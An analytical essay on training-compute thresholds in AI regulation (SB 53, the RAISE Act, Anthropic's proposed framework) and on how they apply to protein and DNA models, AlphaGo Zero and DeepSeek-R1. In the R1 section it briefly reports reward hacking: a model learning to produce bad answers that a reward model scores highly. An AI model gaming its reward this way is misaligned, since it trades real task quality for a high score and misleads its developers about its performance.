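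The compute figure alone determines whether a developer has duties under SB 53. All frontier developers must publish information about new frontier models and report serious safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation directly. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model that a developer made by distilling such a model, provided that the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP implies that $5 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 8-billion-parameter student in the earlier European example used 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP,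 including the computation for running its teacher, which comes to about $600,000. The clause would therefore have covered large distillation projects but not that one.

Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same 10²⁶ figure and a $500 million revenue test in place of the cost test. Reinforcement learning and later modifications also count in New York to the extent that it adopted California's wording on computing power. It is less clear whether the amended act kept the distillation clause. Illinois has its own law, SB 315, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, groups with the California and New York laws as an attempt to govern frontier AI.

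| | Compute figure | Money test | Later training and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | None | No rule |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count; no clause on distillation |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | 10²⁶ | Over $100 million in compute cost | Covers distilled models above $5 million in compute cost |

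### The proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). When it endorsed SB 53 earlier, it called that bill's higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered.

Under the framework, a developer would have duties only if it developed models that require more than 10²⁵ training FLOP and had either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also expects that dangerous models may take less computation to train in future, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

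The scope provision doesn't define "training FLOP", so, like the executive order, it leaves unclear whether computation used for rollouts, synthetic data and teacher models counts. The consequences are milder because the framework attaches duties to companies rather than to individual models. A covered developer would have to publish a risk report every six months on all the models it serves to outsiders. That report would include a small distilled model from a large company, however little computation went into it, while the same model from a start-up would go unreported.

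Anthropic then turned these ideas into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected the next day. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies", but expected the bill to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

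Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay that day urging Congress to let the government halt the development of dangerous models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks's argument that leading models take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times the proposed figure, so the rules would reach developers of much weaker systems. He also argued that large laboratories would gain an advantage because they could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

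The arithmetic is right, and the argument has force against a threshold based on compute alone. At $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, many start-ups could afford to cross the line. But the framework's second condition, a money test, would exempt nearly all of them, and the EconoTimes account of Sacks's remarks doesn't mention it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the draft bill as putting the framework into practice but attributes the money test only to the framework. Sacks is describing a real problem if the draft omits the test. Otherwise, his objection applies mainly to companies that grow enough to meet it.

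With the money test in place, a low compute threshold places little burden on small companies. It also deals better with newer training methods, because it covers companies that meet the money test but whose models stay below 10²⁶ by relying on efficient methods or a strong teacher model. A threshold of 10²⁷ would cover only the companies with the largest training runs, and these may not have the most capable models if reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability with little computation.

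Sacks's worry about small companies predates this bill. a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, an interview by a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, made a similar case against a Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Midha argued that as algorithms improve and computing gets cheaper, a threshold fixed at a number of operations will cover more and more models. Cheaper computing does have that effect, but better algorithms have the opposite effect because they let a developer reach a given level of capability with fewer operations and stay below the threshold.

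The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, sets its training threshold in dollars rather than operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and if prices halved it would buy twice that.

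Most of Anthropic's critics had other complaints. Safety advocates thought the draft too weak, chiefly because it would override state laws and make it hard to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to four criticisms, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. One concerns "risk thresholds", which are the numbers of deaths and dollars of damage that would justify blocking a model, not the compute figure. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

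Hashim expects the draft to displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A federal law that borrowed the framework's undefined term "training FLOP" would then replace California's explicit rule on counting compute from reinforcement learning and later modifications. An agency could fill the gap with its own rules if the law allowed it. But Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who considers the draft's rulemaking powers almost nonexistent.

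### Why biological models had a lower threshold

All of these proposals count every operation equally, whatever the model learns from. The exception was Executive Order 14110, which set a lower threshold for biological sequence data. These data are strings of letters representing the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins. Developers train models on them much as they train language models, by having them predict missing or following letters, so the formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token still applies.

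The order gave no reason for setting the figure at 10²³, but two are plausible. First, biological models were much smaller than text models. The largest version of ESM-2, a protein model that Meta released in 2022, had 15 billion parameters and took about 7 × 10²² FLOP to train. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have been more than a thousand times that amount and would have covered no biological model. Second, a model that can only design proteins has a narrow range of skills, but some of them could bear directly on biological weapons, whereas a text model of the same size is unlikely to be dangerous in any field.

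At least three published models have passed 10²³:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM (proteins, 2023) | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²³ |
| ESM3 (proteins, 2024) | 98 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ |
| Evo 2 (DNA, 2025) | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

The ESM3 figure comes from *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2025), by the model's developers at the company EvolutionaryScale. The other two figures are calculated with the formula. The Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University built xTrimoPGLM. The non-profit Arc Institute and its partners built Evo 2 and released it a month after Trump revoked the order. For comparison, Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 text model, with 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, took roughly 7 × 10²³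 FLOP. Training one of the world's largest protein models therefore takes about as much computation as training a small chatbot.

The word "primarily" made the lower threshold awkward to apply. ESM3 learned from the sequences, three-dimensional structures and functions of proteins, and other models had predicted many of those structures. Whether such a model was trained primarily on sequence data depends on whether predicted structures count as sequence data, a term the order didn't define.

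Adding ordinary text to the training data could also take a model out of scope. Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on DNA, twenty times the biological threshold, and then with 3 × 10²⁴ on text. Biological data would account for only 40 per cent of the total of 5 × 10²⁴, so arguably the general threshold of 10²⁶ would apply instead, and the model would be below it. The extra training would not have removed anything the model had learned about DNA. The same would apply to a developer that fine-tuned a large language model on biological data.

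### Whether more computation makes better biological models

A lower threshold makes sense only if computation tracks capability in biology too. In *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained more than 300 protein models with up to 10.7 billion parameters and found that loss falls predictably, following scaling laws like those for text. They also ran short of data. When they repeated a standard collection of protein sequences, models that predict the next letter gained less and less, and models that fill in missing letters began to memorise their training data.

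Lower loss doesn't always bring better performance on biological tasks. In one common test, a model predicts how a small change to a protein affects how well it works, and researchers compare the prediction with laboratory measurements. ProteinGym, a benchmark by Notin, Kollasch and colleagues (2023), includes measurements from more than 200 such experiments. The version of ESM-2 with 15 billion parameters has 23 times as many as the version with 650 million, but does no better on average. Its predictions have a correlation of about 0.40 with the measurements, compared with about 0.41 for the smaller model.

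Hou and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Understanding Protein Language Model Scaling on Mutation Effect Prediction*. The models score a mutation by how much it lowers the protein's predicted probability. A small model spreads probability across many amino acids at nearly every position, so all mutations get similar scores. A very large model can assign so much probability to the original protein that almost every mutation scores as harmful, and it too fails to separate harmful mutations from harmless ones. ESM-2 predicted mutation effects best between these extremes, when its uncertainty at each position was equivalent to a choice among three to six equally likely amino acids. More training compute can push a model past that range.

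Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) had found a broader version of the same pattern in *Feature Reuse and Scaling*. In 370 experiments adapting protein models to particular tasks, pre-training nearly always helped, but on most tasks more of it didn't help further. Predicting protein structure was an exception, and larger versions of ESM-2 had already proved better at it. Vieira, Handojo and Wilke (2025) similarly found, in *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*, that models of about 600 million parameters performed nearly as well as models many times their size when laboratory data were scarce.

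Scaling has worked better for designing new proteins, which is also closer to the concern behind the order. In *Scaling unlocks broader generation and deeper functional understanding of proteins*, Bhatnagar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models with up to 46 billion parameters. The larger models generated workable proteins from a wider range of families and improved more with further training on laboratory results.

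Hayes and colleagues measured the effect of scale and post-training together. They asked ESM3 to design proteins with certain atoms in specified places, and checked the designs with structure-prediction software. The versions with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters solved 9.5, 19 and 26.8 per cent of the tasks. The researchers then trained each version on pairs of its own better and worse designs, which raised the figures to 18.8, 37.4 and 65.5 per cent. The largest model gained the most, so scale still mattered. But the 7-billion-parameter model with this extra training beat the 98-billion-parameter model without it, and a regulator who ranked the two by pre-training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

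Training compute is a weaker guide to capability for biological models than for text models, and how much weaker depends on the task. Most of the evidence for this is about proteins and may not apply to DNA models such as Evo 2, but it gives little support for setting a biological threshold by dividing the general one by a thousand. The 10²³ threshold picked out the largest biological models of its time, which is a reasonable use for a filter. It didn't mark a level of danger equal to that of a text model at 10²⁶, and nobody has shown that a fixed ratio can match the two kinds of model by danger.

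A regulator may learn more from the choice of data. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data, and the model performed poorly on those viruses, as intended. EvolutionaryScale removed viruses and listed toxins from the training data for the small, openly released version of ESM3. Training on the same number of sequences with dangerous ones included would have taken the same number of operations.

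Neither California's law nor Anthropic's framework retains a lower compute threshold for biological data. ESM3 and Evo 2 used far less than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, and a model trained only on proteins or DNA may not meet SB 53's requirement that the training data be broad. ESM3 and Evo 2 would also fail the European Commission's indicative criterion for general-purpose models, because they don't produce language, images or video. Anthropic's framework lists biological weapons first among the risks it aims to prevent, but its threshold is more than four times Evo 2's training compute, and a non-profit institute is unlikely to meet its financial criterion. Under all three sets of rules, scrutiny of biological risk falls mainly on large general-purpose models.

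## AlphaGo Zero: capability with no human data

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, whereas protein and DNA models learn from data that people had to collect. It started from the rules and random moves, played millions of games against itself, and became stronger than the programs that had beaten the best human players. Almost all of its training computation went into playing those games, so its total depends heavily on whether the count includes them.

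### How the program learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.

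Before choosing each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which uses 1,600 simulations to explore how the game might continue. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves that did well in earlier simulations and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the result updates the average score of every move that led there. Promising moves therefore get more simulations, and at the end the program turns the number of simulations through each move into a new set of probabilities. These usually pick out much stronger moves than the network's original probabilities.

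The improved probabilities then become training targets. When a game ends, the rules determine the winner, and each position in the game becomes a training example. The training process adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss:

- loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it. The search gave each move the probability π and the network gave it p, and the sum runs over all moves. The last term keeps the parameters θ from growing too large. Training therefore teaches the network to predict in one evaluation what the search took 1,600 evaluations to find, so the next search starts from better predictions and finds even better moves.

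Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero in two separate runs. After the first, which took three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. The second run trained a network with about twice as many layers for 40 days, on 29 million games. This larger network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Its Elo rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to win about three games in four.

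For comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design and size on human games. It predicted 54 per cent of professional players' moves, against 49 per cent for the self-taught network, yet the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within a day. The better predictor of human moves was therefore the weaker player, whereas researchers usually treat better prediction of human writing as progress in text models.

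### Counting the whole run

Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing a move by search takes about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on that move takes about 10¹¹ FLOP, a ratio of 540. The ratio is so high because the search uses 1,600 forward passes, while training uses one forward and one backward pass, which together take as much computation as three forward passes. Counting only the computation used for parameter updates would therefore capture about 0.2 per cent of the total.

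These per-move figures fit the larger network, so they apply to the 40-day run. Assuming an average of 200 moves per game, the 29 million games contained 5.8 billion moves. The updates used 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or about 6.3 billion in total, so the network trained on each move roughly once.

- search: 5.8 billion × 5.4 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP
- updates: 6.3 billion × 10¹¹ ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

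The total is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3 per cent of the European threshold of 10²⁵. It stays well below the threshold for any possible game length. With 100 moves per game it would be about 1.6 × 10²³, and even if every game had reached the limit of 722 moves, it would be only about a ninth of the threshold. The three-day run, which achieved superhuman play, used a network that needed about half as much compute per evaluation. Its total was roughly 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, about a four-hundredth of the threshold.

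The formula 6 × parameters × tokens undercounts AlphaGo Zero's compute because it omits search and assumes that the network uses each parameter once per token. AlphaGo Zero's network is convolutional, so it applies the same small filters at every point on the board. The published design implies about 46 million parameters, and the network uses nearly all of them 361 times per position. Counting each position as one token gives 6 × 46 million × 6.3 billion, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Counting each point on the board as a token corrects the figure for the updates but still leaves out the search.

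| What the estimate includes | FLOP | Share of 10²³ | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter formula, one token per position | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 0.002% | 0.00002% |
| Parameter updates | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| Parameter updates and search | 3.1 × 10²³ | 310% | 3.1% |

AlphaGo Zero falls far below the European Commission's 10²³ criterion on the strict reading, which counts only updates, and well above it on the broad reading, which also counts the search. Its outputs would rule it out on either reading.

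A hardware-based estimate counts all the work the chips did, including the search, but only if it covers every machine. Silver and colleagues ran the parameter updates on 64 graphics chips. At about 0.4 seconds each, the 5.8 billion searches would have taken more than 70 years one after another, so finishing in 40 days required running nearly 700 at a time. A regulator who saw records only for the 64 chips would miss nearly all the computation.

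The games used to test new networks are harder to classify. After every 1,000 updates, the system tested the new network in 400 games against the best network so far. If the new network won more than 55 per cent, it took over generating the training games. At that rate, the 40-day run included about 1.2 million test games, which would have taken about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is 4 per cent of the total, but about 20 times the computation for all the updates. The Commission's exemption for evaluations doesn't clearly cover these games, because their results also determined which network produced the next training data.

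### Why the search belongs in the count

Erben and colleagues count the search because it depends on the network's current state, which they think makes the games much less useful for training a different model. An experiment by Silver and colleagues casts doubt on the claim that the games are much less useful. To compare network designs, they trained four networks on the final 2 million games of an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. A newer type of layer raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points, and combining the move and value predictions in one network added about another 600. The four networks hadn't played those games but could evidently learn a lot from them.

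The search counts under the Commission's general rule whether or not the games can be reused, because it clearly contributed to the network's capabilities. Without it, the network would have had no better moves to learn from than the ones it already preferred. But reuse does create a problem when a second developer trains on the saved games. Under the test that Erben and colleagues propose, that developer could treat the games as ordinary reusable data and leave the search behind them out of its count.

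### Whether more computation makes stronger players

DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applies much the same procedure as AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as Go. Other researchers have since used AlphaZero on simpler games to measure how playing strength grows with computation.

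In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so he could vary the difficulty by changing the size. He trained about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and rated copies saved during training by having them play each other. He used an existing program that plays perfectly on these boards as a fixed reference point. The largest runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the European threshold.

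On every board, the best rating for a given amount of computation stayed at the level of random play at first, then rose steadily, and levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, ten times the computation added about 500 Elo points, and a model with twice as much computation as its opponent won roughly two-thirds of the games. Results from small boards also predicted results on larger ones. The computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size, so a 9 × 9 board needed more than 100,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board.

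Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar regularity in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They trained networks of many sizes, repeated each run six times, and rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. They defined playing strength so that an agent twice as strong as its opponent has two-to-one odds of winning. When they used the best network size for each compute budget, strength was proportional to training computation raised to the power 0.55 in both games. At that rate, ten times the computation adds 220 Elo points, and an agent trained with twice its opponent's computation would win about 59 per cent of games.

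Neumann and Gros counted the compute used for search in self-play and left out the updates, the reverse of an updates-only count. They did so because their agents ran about 2,000 forward passes for every backward pass, so this omits almost none of the self-play compute.

They calculate that Jones's results correspond to an exponent of about 1.3, more than twice their own. They don't know why, but suggest that the difference may come from the games or the network designs. Jones varied both the depth and width of his networks, while they varied only the width. Either way, a developer can't assume that the exponent from one game holds in another.

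Within a single game and training method, ability tracks computation quite closely. Measurement is also more direct than for text, since researchers can rate playing strength itself instead of relying on loss. Neumann and Gros found that loss on positions labelled by a game-solving program was a poor guide to how strength grew.

Even within a single game, training computation doesn't fully determine playing strength. An agent that already plays perfectly can't improve with more computation, and strength also depends on network size. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had much smaller networks than the trend from Connect Four and Pentago suggests is best for the computation used. If that trend applied to Go, DeepMind could have trained a stronger player with the same computation by using a network up to 100 times larger. Neumann and Gros are cautious about this extrapolation because Go is far more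 complex and DeepMind used a different type of network.

Larger networks can also play worse. Neumann and Gros (2024, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*) found that in Checkers and Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. They connect this to the fact that many different games end in the same few positions, which makes those positions unusually common in the training data. The larger networks became better at judging these final positions but worse at judging the early positions that matter more for winning. In Oware, agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play wasn't the limit. A larger network takes more operations per evaluation, so these weaker players used more computation per evaluation than the stronger, smaller ones.

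### Search during training and search during play

A program can also search more when it plays. Without any search, the final AlphaGo Zero network had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search. With five seconds of search per move, it reached 5,185. Search during play therefore added more than 2,000 points, using computation that a count of training operations leaves out.

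Jones measured how far computation in training and computation during play can replace each other in Hex. On the 9 × 9 board, a model with ten times the training computation needed only about a fifteenth of the search during play to reach the same strength. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a curve to his data on search during play, holding search in training constant. The curve accurately predicted results at larger amounts of search during play.

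Jones suggests that the exchange is possible because search during play has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve the network's decisions across all the positions it may meet. A developer also trains the network only once but runs the search at every move. If the exchange rate from Hex applied to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind could have cut training computation to a tenth, saving 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and made up for it with 15 times as much search during play. The extra search would take about 7.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per move, so the program could make some 370 million moves before using up the saving. A program that plays only occasionally could therefore reach the same strength with much less training computation and less computation in total.

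### The same total in Go and in language

The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. That is almost exactly the estimate for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write short articles. AlphaGo Zero played Go better than any person, but it could do only that, because its network accepts only positions on a 19 × 19 board and outputs only moves and an estimate of the winner. AlphaZero's method was more general, but DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game.

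There is no common scale for comparing how much capability the two models gained from their training compute. Even within one game, Hex, an amount of compute that produces perfect play on a small board may produce little better than random play on a large one. Training compute can therefore help a regulator compare two Go programs that learned by similar methods, or two language models, but equal totals for a Go program and a language model don't imply equal capability or risk.

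The European generality requirement easily excludes a program that plays only one board game. It helps less with a language model that learns through self-play, because the model already has broad abilities that self-play might improve.

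## DeepSeek-R1 and o1: large gains from a small share of the computation

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Its forerunner, R1-Zero, learned to do this in much the same way that AlphaGo Zero learned Go. Fixed rules scored its attempts, and it had no human solutions to copy. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves, R1-Zero started from a model already trained on trillions of tokens of text. That pre-training took nearly all of R1-Zero's computation, but the small share used for reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a difficult mathematics test from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

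### How R1-Zero learned to reason

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on questions whose answers a program can check. The base model is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The questions included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 programming-competition problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is correct.

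Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, 512 answers in all. An answer consisted of reasoning followed by a result, and could run to 32,768 tokens.
2. A program scored every answer by fixed rules. A mathematics answer earned a point if its result matched the known one, and code had to pass a set of tests. Answers also earned credit for separating the reasoning from the result in the required format.
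3. The program compared each score with the other scores for the same question.
4. Training changed the parameters to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The comparison in part 3 gives each answer an "advantage", A:

- A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 scores for that question. Assuming the formatting is equally good in all 16 answers, if 4 are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. On an easy question with 15 right answers, each right answer has an advantage of only about 0.26, and the wrong one has about −3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

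The update then tries to increase this quantity, averaged over the answers:

- min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − βD

The ratio ρ is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function limits ρ to a fixed range around 1, which removes the incentive to change the model very far based on one batch. The penalty D measures how far the model has drifted from a frozen reference copy, and β is its weight, set to 0.001. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

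This method is called group relative policy optimisation. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, also trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how well an answer will turn out. The newer method does not need that network because it compares answers within a group. Scoring by rules also removes the need for a reward model, which DeepSeek had another reason to avoid: in long training runs, a model can learn to produce bad answers that a reward model scores highly. When the company later used a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

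The mathematics test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. Guo and colleagues had the model answer each question many times, and its average score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports a rise from 10 to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps. Epoch's starting score doesn't match the paper's, but its final score fits an earlier stage of the run. Scores jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer.

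The model also wrote much longer answers as training went on, though the scoring didn't reward length. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and it came to use words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often.

V3-Base's training text runs to July 2024, so it could have included the AIME questions from earlier that year. DeepSeek removed passages that shared a run of ten words with test questions, but admits that this doesn't catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is better evidence because it appeared after R1's training. R1 solved 75 per cent of it, compared with 22 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built from the same base. That gap may understate the effect of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek had already trained V3 to imitate the reasoning of an earlier R1-series model, according to the technical report that Willison quotes in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*.

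R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and followed instructions badly. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to write most of a set of about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned on those, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024, only slightly higher than R1-Zero, but was much better at following instructions and at open-ended writing.

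### Why R1 stays below the threshold

DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took:

- 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The pre-training computation was a third of the European threshold of 10²⁵ and a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. The later training would have needed twice as much computation as the pre-training to bring the total to 10²⁵, and even the highest estimate for R1's reinforcement learning is far below that.

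That estimate is from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, published shortly after the model's release. The first version of DeepSeek's paper didn't give the number of answers the model wrote per step, so Epoch used figures from the company's earlier work: 1,024 questions per step, with 64 answers to each. It assumed 8,000 steps and an average answer of 4,000 tokens. It also counted 8 operations per active parameter per token, partly because V3's attention mechanism needs unusually many operations on long texts. Epoch estimated a total of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used in pre-training. It warned that the number of answers per step was its largest source of uncertainty.

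The version of the paper published in Nature in 2025 includes the missing numbers. DeepSeek used 512 answers per step, while Epoch had assumed 65,536. With that figure and 10,400 steps, Epoch's formula gives about 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of its original estimate.

The paper also reports that training R1-Zero used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* lists the H800's peak speed as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. It assumes that reinforcement learning reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of that peak, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does.

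- 101,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 5 to 20% ≈ 1.8 to 7.2 × 10²² FLOP

| Basis of the estimate for R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's assumed batch size | 6.1 × 10²³ | 18% |
| Disclosed batch size, same formula | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 0.2% |
| Disclosed chip-hours | 1.8 to 7.2 × 10²² | 0.5 to 2.2% |

The chip-hours rule out the original estimate. The chips would have performed only 3.6 × 10²³ operations even if they had run at full speed throughout. At the 8-bit peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second that Epoch used for V3's pre-training, they would have performed 5.5 × 10²³, which is still below the estimate.

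The two lower estimates differ by a factor of 3 to 11, probably because the answers averaged more than 4,000 tokens. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, and the reference copy's forward passes are included, the parameter method gives about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is within the range estimated from chip-hours. The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning added about 1 or 2 per cent to R1-Zero's training computation, and that the widely repeated figure of "one-fifth" is about ten times too high.

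Making R1 took another 46,000 chip-hours, including 5,000 to create the fine-tuning data. All the work after V3-Base took 147,000 chip-hours, compared with about 2.66 million for pre-training. At the rental price of $2 an hour that both DeepSeek and Epoch assume, the later work cost $294,000 and pre-training cost $5.3 million. R1's cumulative total is therefore about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch's old figures would put it at about 4.5 × 10²⁴, assuming the second round of reinforcement learning used as much compute as the first. Both totals are less than half the European threshold.

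Another company could also have made R1 from V3-Base without becoming R1's provider under the European Commission's indicative one-third criterion. A third of V3-Base's computation is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at least ten times what the disclosed chip-hours imply for all the training that turned V3-Base into R1.

### An exemption that covers the decisive stage

Erben and colleagues propose exempting activities that use less than 20 per cent of total computation from detailed tracking, which would have exempted R1's post-training. They cite R1 as a sign that the balance of computation is shifting, and say that DeepSeek put about 20 per cent of its computation into post-training. Their source is an early estimate by Epoch, but that estimate was a fifth of pre-training, or about a sixth of the total. According to the disclosed figures, all of R1's post-training took only 1 to 3 per cent. A provider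 could have declared everything after pre-training minor and given no further detail, although this stage produced the gains in reasoning.

The omission wouldn't have moved R1 across the threshold, because 3 per cent of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations is too small a change. But it would matter to a regulator who used the report to decide which models to examine more closely. Erben and colleagues would let the authority ask for more information, but the authority would first need to know that the provider had used reinforcement learning, and for what. It would learn more from a short description of each training stage than from a precise count of operations.

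### GPT-4o and o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, four months before R1. Epoch AI compares o1 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 in its "high" setting scored 77. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they scored 50 and 95 per cent respectively.

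The comparison for o1 is less secure than the one for R1-Zero, because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, and Epoch calls both the shared base model and the figures for computation its best guesses. Epoch thinks o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10 per cent as much computation as GPT-4o's pre-training. OpenAI has published only relative figures, such as that o3, the next model, had ten times as much reasoning training as o1. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, Epoch worked out the likely scale from comparable models, including R1 at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek's disclosure has since shown that this estimate for R1 was much too high, and the guess for o1 rests partly on it. OpenAI may still have used far more computation than DeepSeek did.

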